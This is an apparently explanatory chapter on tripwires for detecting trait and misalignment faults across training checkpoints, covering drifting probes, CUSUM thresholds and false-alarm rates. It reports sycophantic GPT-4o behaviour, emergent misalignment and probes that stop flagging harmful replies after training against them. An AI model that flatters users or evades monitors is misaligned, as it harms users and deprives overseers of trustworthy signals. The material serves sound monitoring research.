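Self-report can lag behind behavior. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior, the models got better at some narrow predictions, but the training also changed their behavior, so they were partly describing how they had behaved before it. Atkinson and colleagues had found a similar delay with invented characters. To look for a lag, a developer can compare each self-report with the behavioral scores from earlier checkpoints. If the self-report at checkpoint 5 best fits the behavior at checkpoint 3, and the same delay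 recurs later in the run, the gap may close without intervention.

### Internal probes that go out of date

A developer can also look for a trait in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A persona vector is the average difference in activations between text that shows a trait and text that shows its opposite. Measuring how far a checkpoint's activations have moved along this vector takes less work than collecting and rating replies.

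Tracking traits from checkpoint to checkpoint doesn't necessarily give a warning before misalignment appears in behavior. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for seven traits from four models before fine-tuning, then measured movement along them every ten steps to predict the share of misaligned answers. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor flagged four before the measured behavior crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterward.

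When Nghiem and colleagues trained models on harmless answers to the same prompts, the activations still moved 72 percent as far as with dangerous answers in Llama and 65 percent as far in Qwen, so movement alone wasn't a sign of danger. The pattern across the seven traits better distinguished harmless from dangerous training, and the predicted misalignment after harmless training was only 21 percent of the dangerous level in Llama and 39 percent in Qwen.

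The persona vector for a trait can change direction during training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for four traits, including sycophancy, at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo 3 7B. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about .3 with those from the end of pre-training, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

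For a frozen probe of length 1, the consequence is easy to calculate:

change the probe registers = change along the current direction × cosine similarity

At a similarity of .3, the probe would register only 30 percent of a change along the current direction. Its loading has fallen, so the trait may appear to weaken when only how the model represents it has changed. Adding the early vectors to the finished assistant's activations still made it show more of the trait, so a vector can influence a trait but measure it poorly.

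Post-training may move the directions much less. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) built vectors for one behavior with and without activations from the checkpoint after preference training, and the similarity between the vectors was .89 to .96. Drift is a bigger problem when developers train against the probe. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a frozen probe stopped flagging harmful replies even though they could still be distinguished from benign ones.

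Refitting the probe at every checkpoint keeps it current but means the measure changes along with the model, so it is safer to keep both a frozen probe and a refitted one. The developer can run a fixed set of texts, some showing the trait and some not, through every checkpoint. If the frozen probe gets worse at separating the two kinds of text while the refitted probe still separates them well, the frozen probe is out of date. The developer also needs to check the overall size of the activations. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that it changed substantially during pre-training, and they had to rescale by it before they could compare steering across checkpoints.

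## Setting an alarm threshold and counting false alarms

A tripwire is a rule, fixed in advance, that calls for investigation when a monitored number crosses a threshold. The number might be the change in the gap or another statistic from the previous section. The developer will spend time investigating noise if the threshold is too low, but a fault can continue for many checkpoints before anyone looks if it is too high. Manufacturers have the same problem on production lines, and the standard methods for setting a threshold come from their work.

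### False alarms, run length and delay

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes a monitoring rule by its alarm time:

alarm time = first checkpoint at which W > b

Here W is a statistic calculated from all the scores so far, and b is the threshold. A developer can judge such a rule by these quantities:

- The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when the fault is absent. It can refer to a single check or to a whole training run.
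- The average run length is the expected number of checks before an alarm. As the software company SAS puts it in its guidance on control charts, it should be long while the process is on target and short after a shift.
- The detection delay is the number of checkpoints between the start of a fault and the alarm.

Two of the three rules below use a standardized gap:

z = (gap − expected gap) / noise

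The expected gap is the gap a healthy run would have at that checkpoint. In the simplest case, this is the gap at the reference checkpoint. The noise is the standard deviation of the gap's random variation between checkpoints.

### A fixed limit

The simplest tripwire fires when z passes a limit in either direction. If the checks are independent and each has a false-alarm probability of *p*, then:

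average run length without a fault = 1/*p*

chance of at least one false alarm in *n* checks = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Limit on z | False alarms per check | Average run length | At least one false alarm in 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 22 | 61% |
| 2.5 | 1.2% | 81 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 370 | 5% |

A limit of 2 is close to the usual 5 percent significance level, and it would cause at least one false alarm in most healthy runs with 20 checkpoints. A limit of 3 avoids this but misses small faults. If the true gap shifts by one unit of noise, z passes 3 in only 2.3 percent of checks, so with eight checkpoints left, the chance of an alarm before the run ends is 17 percent.

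### Consecutive declines

Another kind of rule counts consecutive drops in a score, whatever their size. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose one in *EvalStop* for companies that run many fine-tuning jobs on shared hardware. A counter goes up by one each time a held-out test score is lower than the previous one, and otherwise returns to zero. When the counter reaches *k* (2 by default), the system ends the job and keeps the best checkpoint.

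Zhang and colleagues tested the two-decline rule on simulated training curves. In their main experiment, 80 percent of the jobs used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a learned reward. In 60 percent of the RLHF runs, the held-out score peaked between 55 and 75 percent of the way through training and then fell by .10 to .30, following the overoptimization curves that Gao and colleagues had measured. In the other 40 percent, the score kept rising, apart from noise. Of the runs the rule stopped, 98.3 percent were faulty (its precision). It caught 99.3 percent of the faulty runs (its recall), and its false-positive rate was 1.5 percent.

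A competing rule, which stopped a job when its training loss leveled off, caught only 38.3 percent of the faulty runs and had a false-positive rate of 24.7 percent. In the simulation, the loss levels off at about the same point in healthy and faulty runs, so it is a poor way to tell them apart.

More noise in the held-out score made the two-decline rule worse on every measure:

| Noise in the score (standard deviation) | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
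|---|---|---|---|
| .01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| .03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| .05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| .08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| .12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

The reported false-positive rates seem too low for RLHF runs. One of the baselines stopped every RLHF job at a fixed point, so its false-positive rate among healthy RLHF runs should be 100 percent, but the reported rate is 64.5 percent. The denominator probably also included the other kinds of fine-tuning job, which that baseline never stopped. If so, the two-decline rule's rate among healthy RLHF runs would be 1.5/64.5, or about 2.3 percent, in the main experiment and about 22 percent at the highest noise level. These corrected rates reproduce the reported precision, which supports this explanation.

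The low false-positive rate also depends on healthy runs whose scores keep rising. A trait score often has no reason to rise. If a developer is training a model to write better code, its warmth may stay level, and each change in the warmth score is then noise. Any three independent scores from the same distribution can appear in six equally likely orders, and one of the six is a steady decline. The probability of two declines in a row is therefore 1/6 for any three checkpoints. Longer series give the rule more chances to fire:

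| Checkpoints in a flat, noisy series | Contains two declines in a row | Contains three declines in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 11% |
| 10 | 77% | 23% |
| 20 | 97% | 47% |

The simulated RLHF jobs were tested after every 15 percent of training, or about six times per run. If the true score had stayed flat, stopping after two consecutive declines would have ended about half of the healthy runs. False alarms are less likely when the true score is rising. With a rise of one standard deviation of the noise between checkpoints, the probability of two declines across three checkpoints falls from 16.7 to 1.6 percent.

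Requiring more declines reduces false alarms, but a short run may end before that many occur. Zhang and colleagues found that the rule stopped 93 jobs with *k* = 2, 57 with *k* = 3, 2 with *k* = 4 and none with *k* = 5. There were almost never enough tests left after the peak to record four declines. More frequent testing helps. The rule saved 24.1 percent of the planned computing time with a test after every 5 percent of training, compared with 0.7 percent when the tests were 30 percent apart.

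Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their curves are idealized and that replaying the rule on real training records is the main missing test.

### CUSUM

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations that a fixed limit would ignore. To detect a widening gap, the developer updates the sum at every checkpoint:

C = max(0, previous C + z − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the alarm fires when C exceeds *h*. The allowance *k* (not the count of declines above) makes the sum drift back toward zero when nothing has changed. The maximum keeps the sum from falling below zero, so a long stretch without a fault doesn't delay the alarm for a later one. A second sum with the signs reversed detects a narrowing gap.

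The usual allowance is half the shift that the developer wants to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that this choice detects that shift with the shortest average delay among all charts with the same average time between false alarms. For a shift of one standard deviation of the noise, the allowance *k* is 0.5 and the threshold *h* is often 5, both in standard deviations.

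*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* illustrates the method with 15 simulated values. The last eight come from a distribution whose mean is about 1.3 standard deviations higher than that of the first seven. Just before the change, C was .14.

| Value after the change | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1.95 | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| C | 1.59 | 2.99 | 4.35 | 4.98 | 5.91 |

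The CUSUM crosses 5 on the fifth value after the change, while no single value in the series comes near a limit of 3. The last point at which C was zero is a rough estimate of when a fault began, and it can help the developer decide which checkpoint to return to. In this series, that estimate is six values too early.

The same source gives average run lengths for rules that watch both directions:

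| Shift, in units of noise | Fixed limit of 3 | CUSUM (*k* = .5, *h* = 5) | CUSUM with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

The CUSUM needs about a quarter as many checks as the fixed limit to detect a shift of one unit of noise, and it raises fewer false alarms. The fixed limit detects very large shifts slightly faster, so many practitioners use both.

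A delay of ten measurements is short on a production line that takes thousands, but it is half of a training run with 20 checkpoints. If a fault of one unit starts just after checkpoint 5, the alarm comes on average around checkpoint 15, after the model has spent ten checkpoints learning the wrong thing. If the fault starts after checkpoint 12, the run will probably end before the alarm comes. Real gaps may take longer to detect, because these figures assume a sudden shift to a new level, while a gap caused by overoptimization grows gradually.

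A head start, in which C begins at *h*/2 instead of zero, shortens the delay in detecting a fault that is there from the beginning, but it also adds false alarms near the start. If a healthy run doesn't trigger the alarm early, its sum soon returns to zero and behaves as it would have without the head start. The average run length without a fault only falls from 465 to 430, but that 7.5 percent drop means that roughly 7.5 percent of healthy runs trigger the alarm near the start. In a run with 20 checkpoints, those early alarms are most of the false alarm risk.

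For short runs, the developer should set the threshold by the probability of any false alarm during the run instead of the average run length. *Practical Properties of the CUSUM Process* (Baron and Malov, 2025) derives thresholds of this kind. A developer without its formulas can simulate many healthy 20-checkpoint series and raise the threshold *h* until only, say, 5 percent cross it.

Reducing the noise often shortens the detection delay more than changing the rule does. In the earlier example of a judge rating with reused prompts, going from 20 prompts to 80 halved the standard error. A fault that shifts the score by one standard error with 20 prompts therefore shifts it by two with 80, which cuts the CUSUM's average delay from 10.4 checkpoints to 4.

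### Many tests and few faults

A developer usually watches many gaps. Comparing three pairs of channels on ten traits at 20 checkpoints takes 600 tests. At the 5 percent level, about 30 of them will raise an alarm even if nothing is wrong.

The expected number of false alarms is still 30, but they will come in clusters because the three gaps for each trait are linked. The gap between judge and behavior is the sum of the gap between judge and self-report and the gap between self-report and behavior. One judge rating that is off by chance can set off two alarms at once, which may look like independent confirmation.

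Dividing the 5 percent by 600 keeps the chance of any false alarm across the whole set below 5 percent. Each test then needs a z of about 3.9. A change must be about 4.8 units of noise to be detected 80 percent of the time in a single check, compared with 2.8 for a single test at the 5 percent level.

Repeating the measurement removes false alarms with less loss of sensitivity. After each alarm, the developer measures both channels again at both checkpoints and investigates further only if the new result also crosses the 5 percent limit. If the two measurements have independent errors, about 1.5 of the 30 false alarms remain. The developer can also run fewer tests by choosing a few traits and pairs in advance to trigger alarms and treating the others as background information.

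Even for a single rule, the share of alarms that are real depends on how common faults are:

share of alarms that are real = (base rate × detection rate) / [base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

Suppose 5 percent of training runs are faulty, and the alarm fires in 80 percent of those and in 10 percent of healthy runs. Out of 1,000 runs, it fires in 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the 950 healthy ones. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 percent, come from faulty runs. The absence of an alarm is more informative here, because only 10 of the 865 runs without one are faulty.

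Precision is high in *EvalStop* partly because so many of the simulated runs were faulty. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the share of faulty RLHF runs from 60 to 20 percent, precision fell from 98.3 to 89.1 percent. They did not test lower shares, but the formula can be used to estimate precision for them. At a noise level of .05, the rule had a recall of 88.9 percent and, after the correction above, a false-alarm rate of about 11 percent among healthy RLHF runs. If only 5 percent of runs were faulty, its precision at that noise level would fall from 91 to about 30 percent.

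Nobody has published a base rate for trait faults in ordinary post-training, but a developer can still calculate how many investigations to expect at each of several plausible rates.

### Correlated checkpoints and a moving baseline

The run lengths above assume independent noise and a known baseline, but training usually provides neither.

Neighboring checkpoints are nearly the same model, and they usually answer the same prompts. If a checkpoint happens to do well on those prompts, the next one probably will too. This correlation affects the three rules differently:

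- With a fixed limit, the expected number of false alarms stays the same, but they come in runs. Several alarms in a row are then weaker evidence than they seem.
- With the two-decline rule, the false-alarm rate can rise. If the score wanders so that each step is equally likely to go up or down, the probability of two declines across three checkpoints is 1/4 instead of 1/6.
- A CUSUM suffers most, because correlated errors add up instead of canceling. If each checkpoint's error has a correlation of .5 with the previous one and the correlation fades steadily, the long-run noise in the sum is about 1.7 times as large as the tables assume.

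A developer who measures the reference checkpoint only once carries that measurement's error into every later comparison. The error is typically one unit of noise, and a CUSUM would flag it after about ten checkpoints, just as it would a true shift of that size. With a fixed limit of 3, the error raises false alarms per check from 0.27 to 3.4 percent. Averaging ten independent measurements of the reference gap reduces the error to about a third of a unit.

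A bigger difficulty is that training is meant to change the model. On a production line, any lasting departure from the target is a fault, whereas a run meant to make the model warmer has failed if its warmth score stays constant. Monitoring the gap between two channels instead of the level of either one helps, but if the channels have different loadings on the trait, the expected gap also changes as the trait does. Xie notes that fixed baselines may be inadequate even for deployed systems, since agents may learn or drift.

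In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) studied three models whose accuracy began to fall before a detector could establish a healthy baseline. The models tracked budgets, inventories and similar records through conversations of 100 turns. Their accuracy fell from about 60 percent in the first five turns to about 10 percent after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. For most configurations of the accuracy monitor, no threshold kept false alarms to 5 percent.

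The monitors that didn't need known correct answers were not much better. For GPT-4o-mini, the text similarity of repeated replies rose from .94 to .98 while accuracy collapsed, so an alarm set to fire when similarity fell would not have fired. Agreement among the repeated answers fell from .79 to .64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was gone.

Healthy earlier runs with the same recipe can provide a baseline that changes over training. For example, the expected gap at checkpoint 8 is the average gap at checkpoint 8 in those runs, and the noise includes the differences between runs. A control run without the suspected reward can also provide a baseline, but you can't estimate how much runs vary from a single run.

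Healthy runs are also the only direct way to check the false-alarm rate, and it takes many of them. If a tripwire stays silent in *n* healthy runs, the 95 percent upper limit on its false-alarm rate per run is:

upper limit = 1 − .05^(1/*n*)

If no false alarms occur, Şenol gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound on the false alarm rate of 78 percent after two runs and 22 percent after 12. A developer would need 59 runs without a false alarm to show, at the same confidence level, that the rate is below 5 percent.

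### Thresholds that did not transfer

Developers with few healthy runs may want to borrow a threshold from another model. Şenol tried this in a version of the experiment that prevented the collapse by giving the models a verified summary of the records at every turn. The remaining faults were planned increases in difficulty. Şenol developed an alarm rule on GPT-4o-mini, based on the logical coherence of replies, and applied it unchanged to the other two models. For Gemma 3 12B, it fired in 16 of the 18 conversations that became harder and 3 of the 12 that did not. For Llama-3 70B, it fired in 11 of 18 and 6 of 12, so an alarm was almost no evidence of a change.

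A CUSUM on accuracy did better. With thresholds from GPT-4o-mini, it detected 13 of 18 changes in that model and 14 of 18 in Llama. False alarms rose from 0 to 3 in 12 stable conversations, which could be chance in such a small sample.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, found that a threshold may not transfer even between samples from the same simulation. They monitored the gap in a medical risk model's error rates between two groups of patients. Their synthetic data covered 16 diseases with three random seeds each, for 48 runs. In every run they introduced a shift after 20 time windows and used a CUSUM to detect it. They set each threshold as a multiple of the gap's standard deviation before the shift.

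| Threshold (standard deviations) | Shifts detected | False alarms | Average run length without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 11 | 52 |

No single seed showed the trade-off between missed faults and false alarms that appears in the table. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one seed, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The seed with most of the missed shifts had the noisiest gap before the shift, so the rule gave it the highest threshold even though its shift was already the hardest to see. Roy and colleagues therefore do not recommend a default threshold. They advise choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate first, then calibrating on data from the population being monitored.

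Neither study monitored training checkpoints or character traits. But a developer who reuses a threshold from another model family or an earlier version of the training recipe makes the same assumption about noise that failed here.

Pooling data is more promising than searching for a better threshold. Şenol calculates how large a fall in accuracy a monitor needs in order to detect it 80 percent of the time, starting from 80 percent accuracy and averaging over 20 turns:

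| Conversations pooled | One look | 67 looks at the same overall false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points |

The smallest detectable change shrinks with the square root of the number of conversations. In a training run, measuring the trait on more prompts at each checkpoint has the same effect.

### Responding to an alarm

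A tripwire doesn't have to stop the run. For deployed systems, Xie lists several possible responses to an alarm: recalibrating the system, falling back on another one, auditing, human review, or suspending a feature. A scale for a training run might look like this:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| z above 2 at one checkpoint | Measure both channels again |
| z above 3, or CUSUM above 5 | Save checkpoints more often and start the follow-up tests |
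| Gap confirmed on unseen prompts | Pause the run while looking for the cause |
| Cause found in the reward | Return to a checkpoint from before the fault and change the reward |

Thresholds can be more sensitive when responding to an alarm takes little effort. A rule whose alarms are false 70 percent of the time is acceptable for deciding when to repeat a measurement, but it would be a bad reason to abandon a run. An investigation is worthwhile when the probability of a real fault times the harm it would prevent is greater than the effort it takes. If 30 percent of alarms are real, the harm prevented has to be more than about 3.3 times the effort of an investigation.

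The developer should write down the thresholds and the responses before the run begins. Otherwise the developer can easily explain away an alarm when a release is close, especially if earlier alarms turned out to be false.

### Choosing checkpoints by the tripwire

A held-out channel stops being held out when the developer uses it to choose a model. *EvalStop* does this by design, keeping the checkpoint with the best monitored score. That may be a reasonable way to save computing time, but the winning score is partly luck, as in the earlier example of ten equal checkpoints. The developer therefore needs to score the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts.

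Retraining until the alarm stays silent makes it more likely that a faulty model will pass. Suppose a training recipe always produces the fault, and the tripwire catches it 80 percent of the time. A single run then has a 20 percent chance of passing. If the developer responds to every alarm by changing the random seed and trying again, the chance that a faulty model passes within five attempts is 1 − .8^5, or 67 percent, even though the tripwire is just as sensitive on each run.

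The same thing can happen slowly over many projects. If a team keeps the reward settings that rarely trip the alarm, it will favor settings that produce healthy models, but also settings whose faults the alarm can't detect. The team's choices have then optimized the tripwire's score, even though nobody trained on it directly.

A developer can limit this by using an alarm to look for a cause rather than to choose between models. If the cause is a flawed reward, correcting it should reduce the fault itself, and new measurements can confirm this. The developer can also record every discarded run, so that the absence of an alarm on the final model counts as one result out of five rather than as a single clean pass. Another option is to reserve one behavioral test for the release decision and keep its results from the people tuning the training.

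### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case of sycophancy that the company's own checks failed to stop. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

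The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable replies.

Before OpenAI released the update, the offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these subjective doubts alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

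No threshold would have caught the fault, because none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the process.

The favorable results were also less independent than they seemed. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had used the same kind of rating as a reward. The test was therefore close to an optimized channel. A model trained to please users would do well on it whether it had become more helpful or only more agreeable. The testers' impressions were closer to a held-out channel, since OpenAI reported no reward based on them, but the company gave more weight to the positive signals from users.

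OpenAI has since committed to treating personality and other behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. This lowers the threshold for an alarm from testers and will also produce false alarms. OpenAI gives no figures for how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so nobody can estimate how many good releases the new rule would delay.
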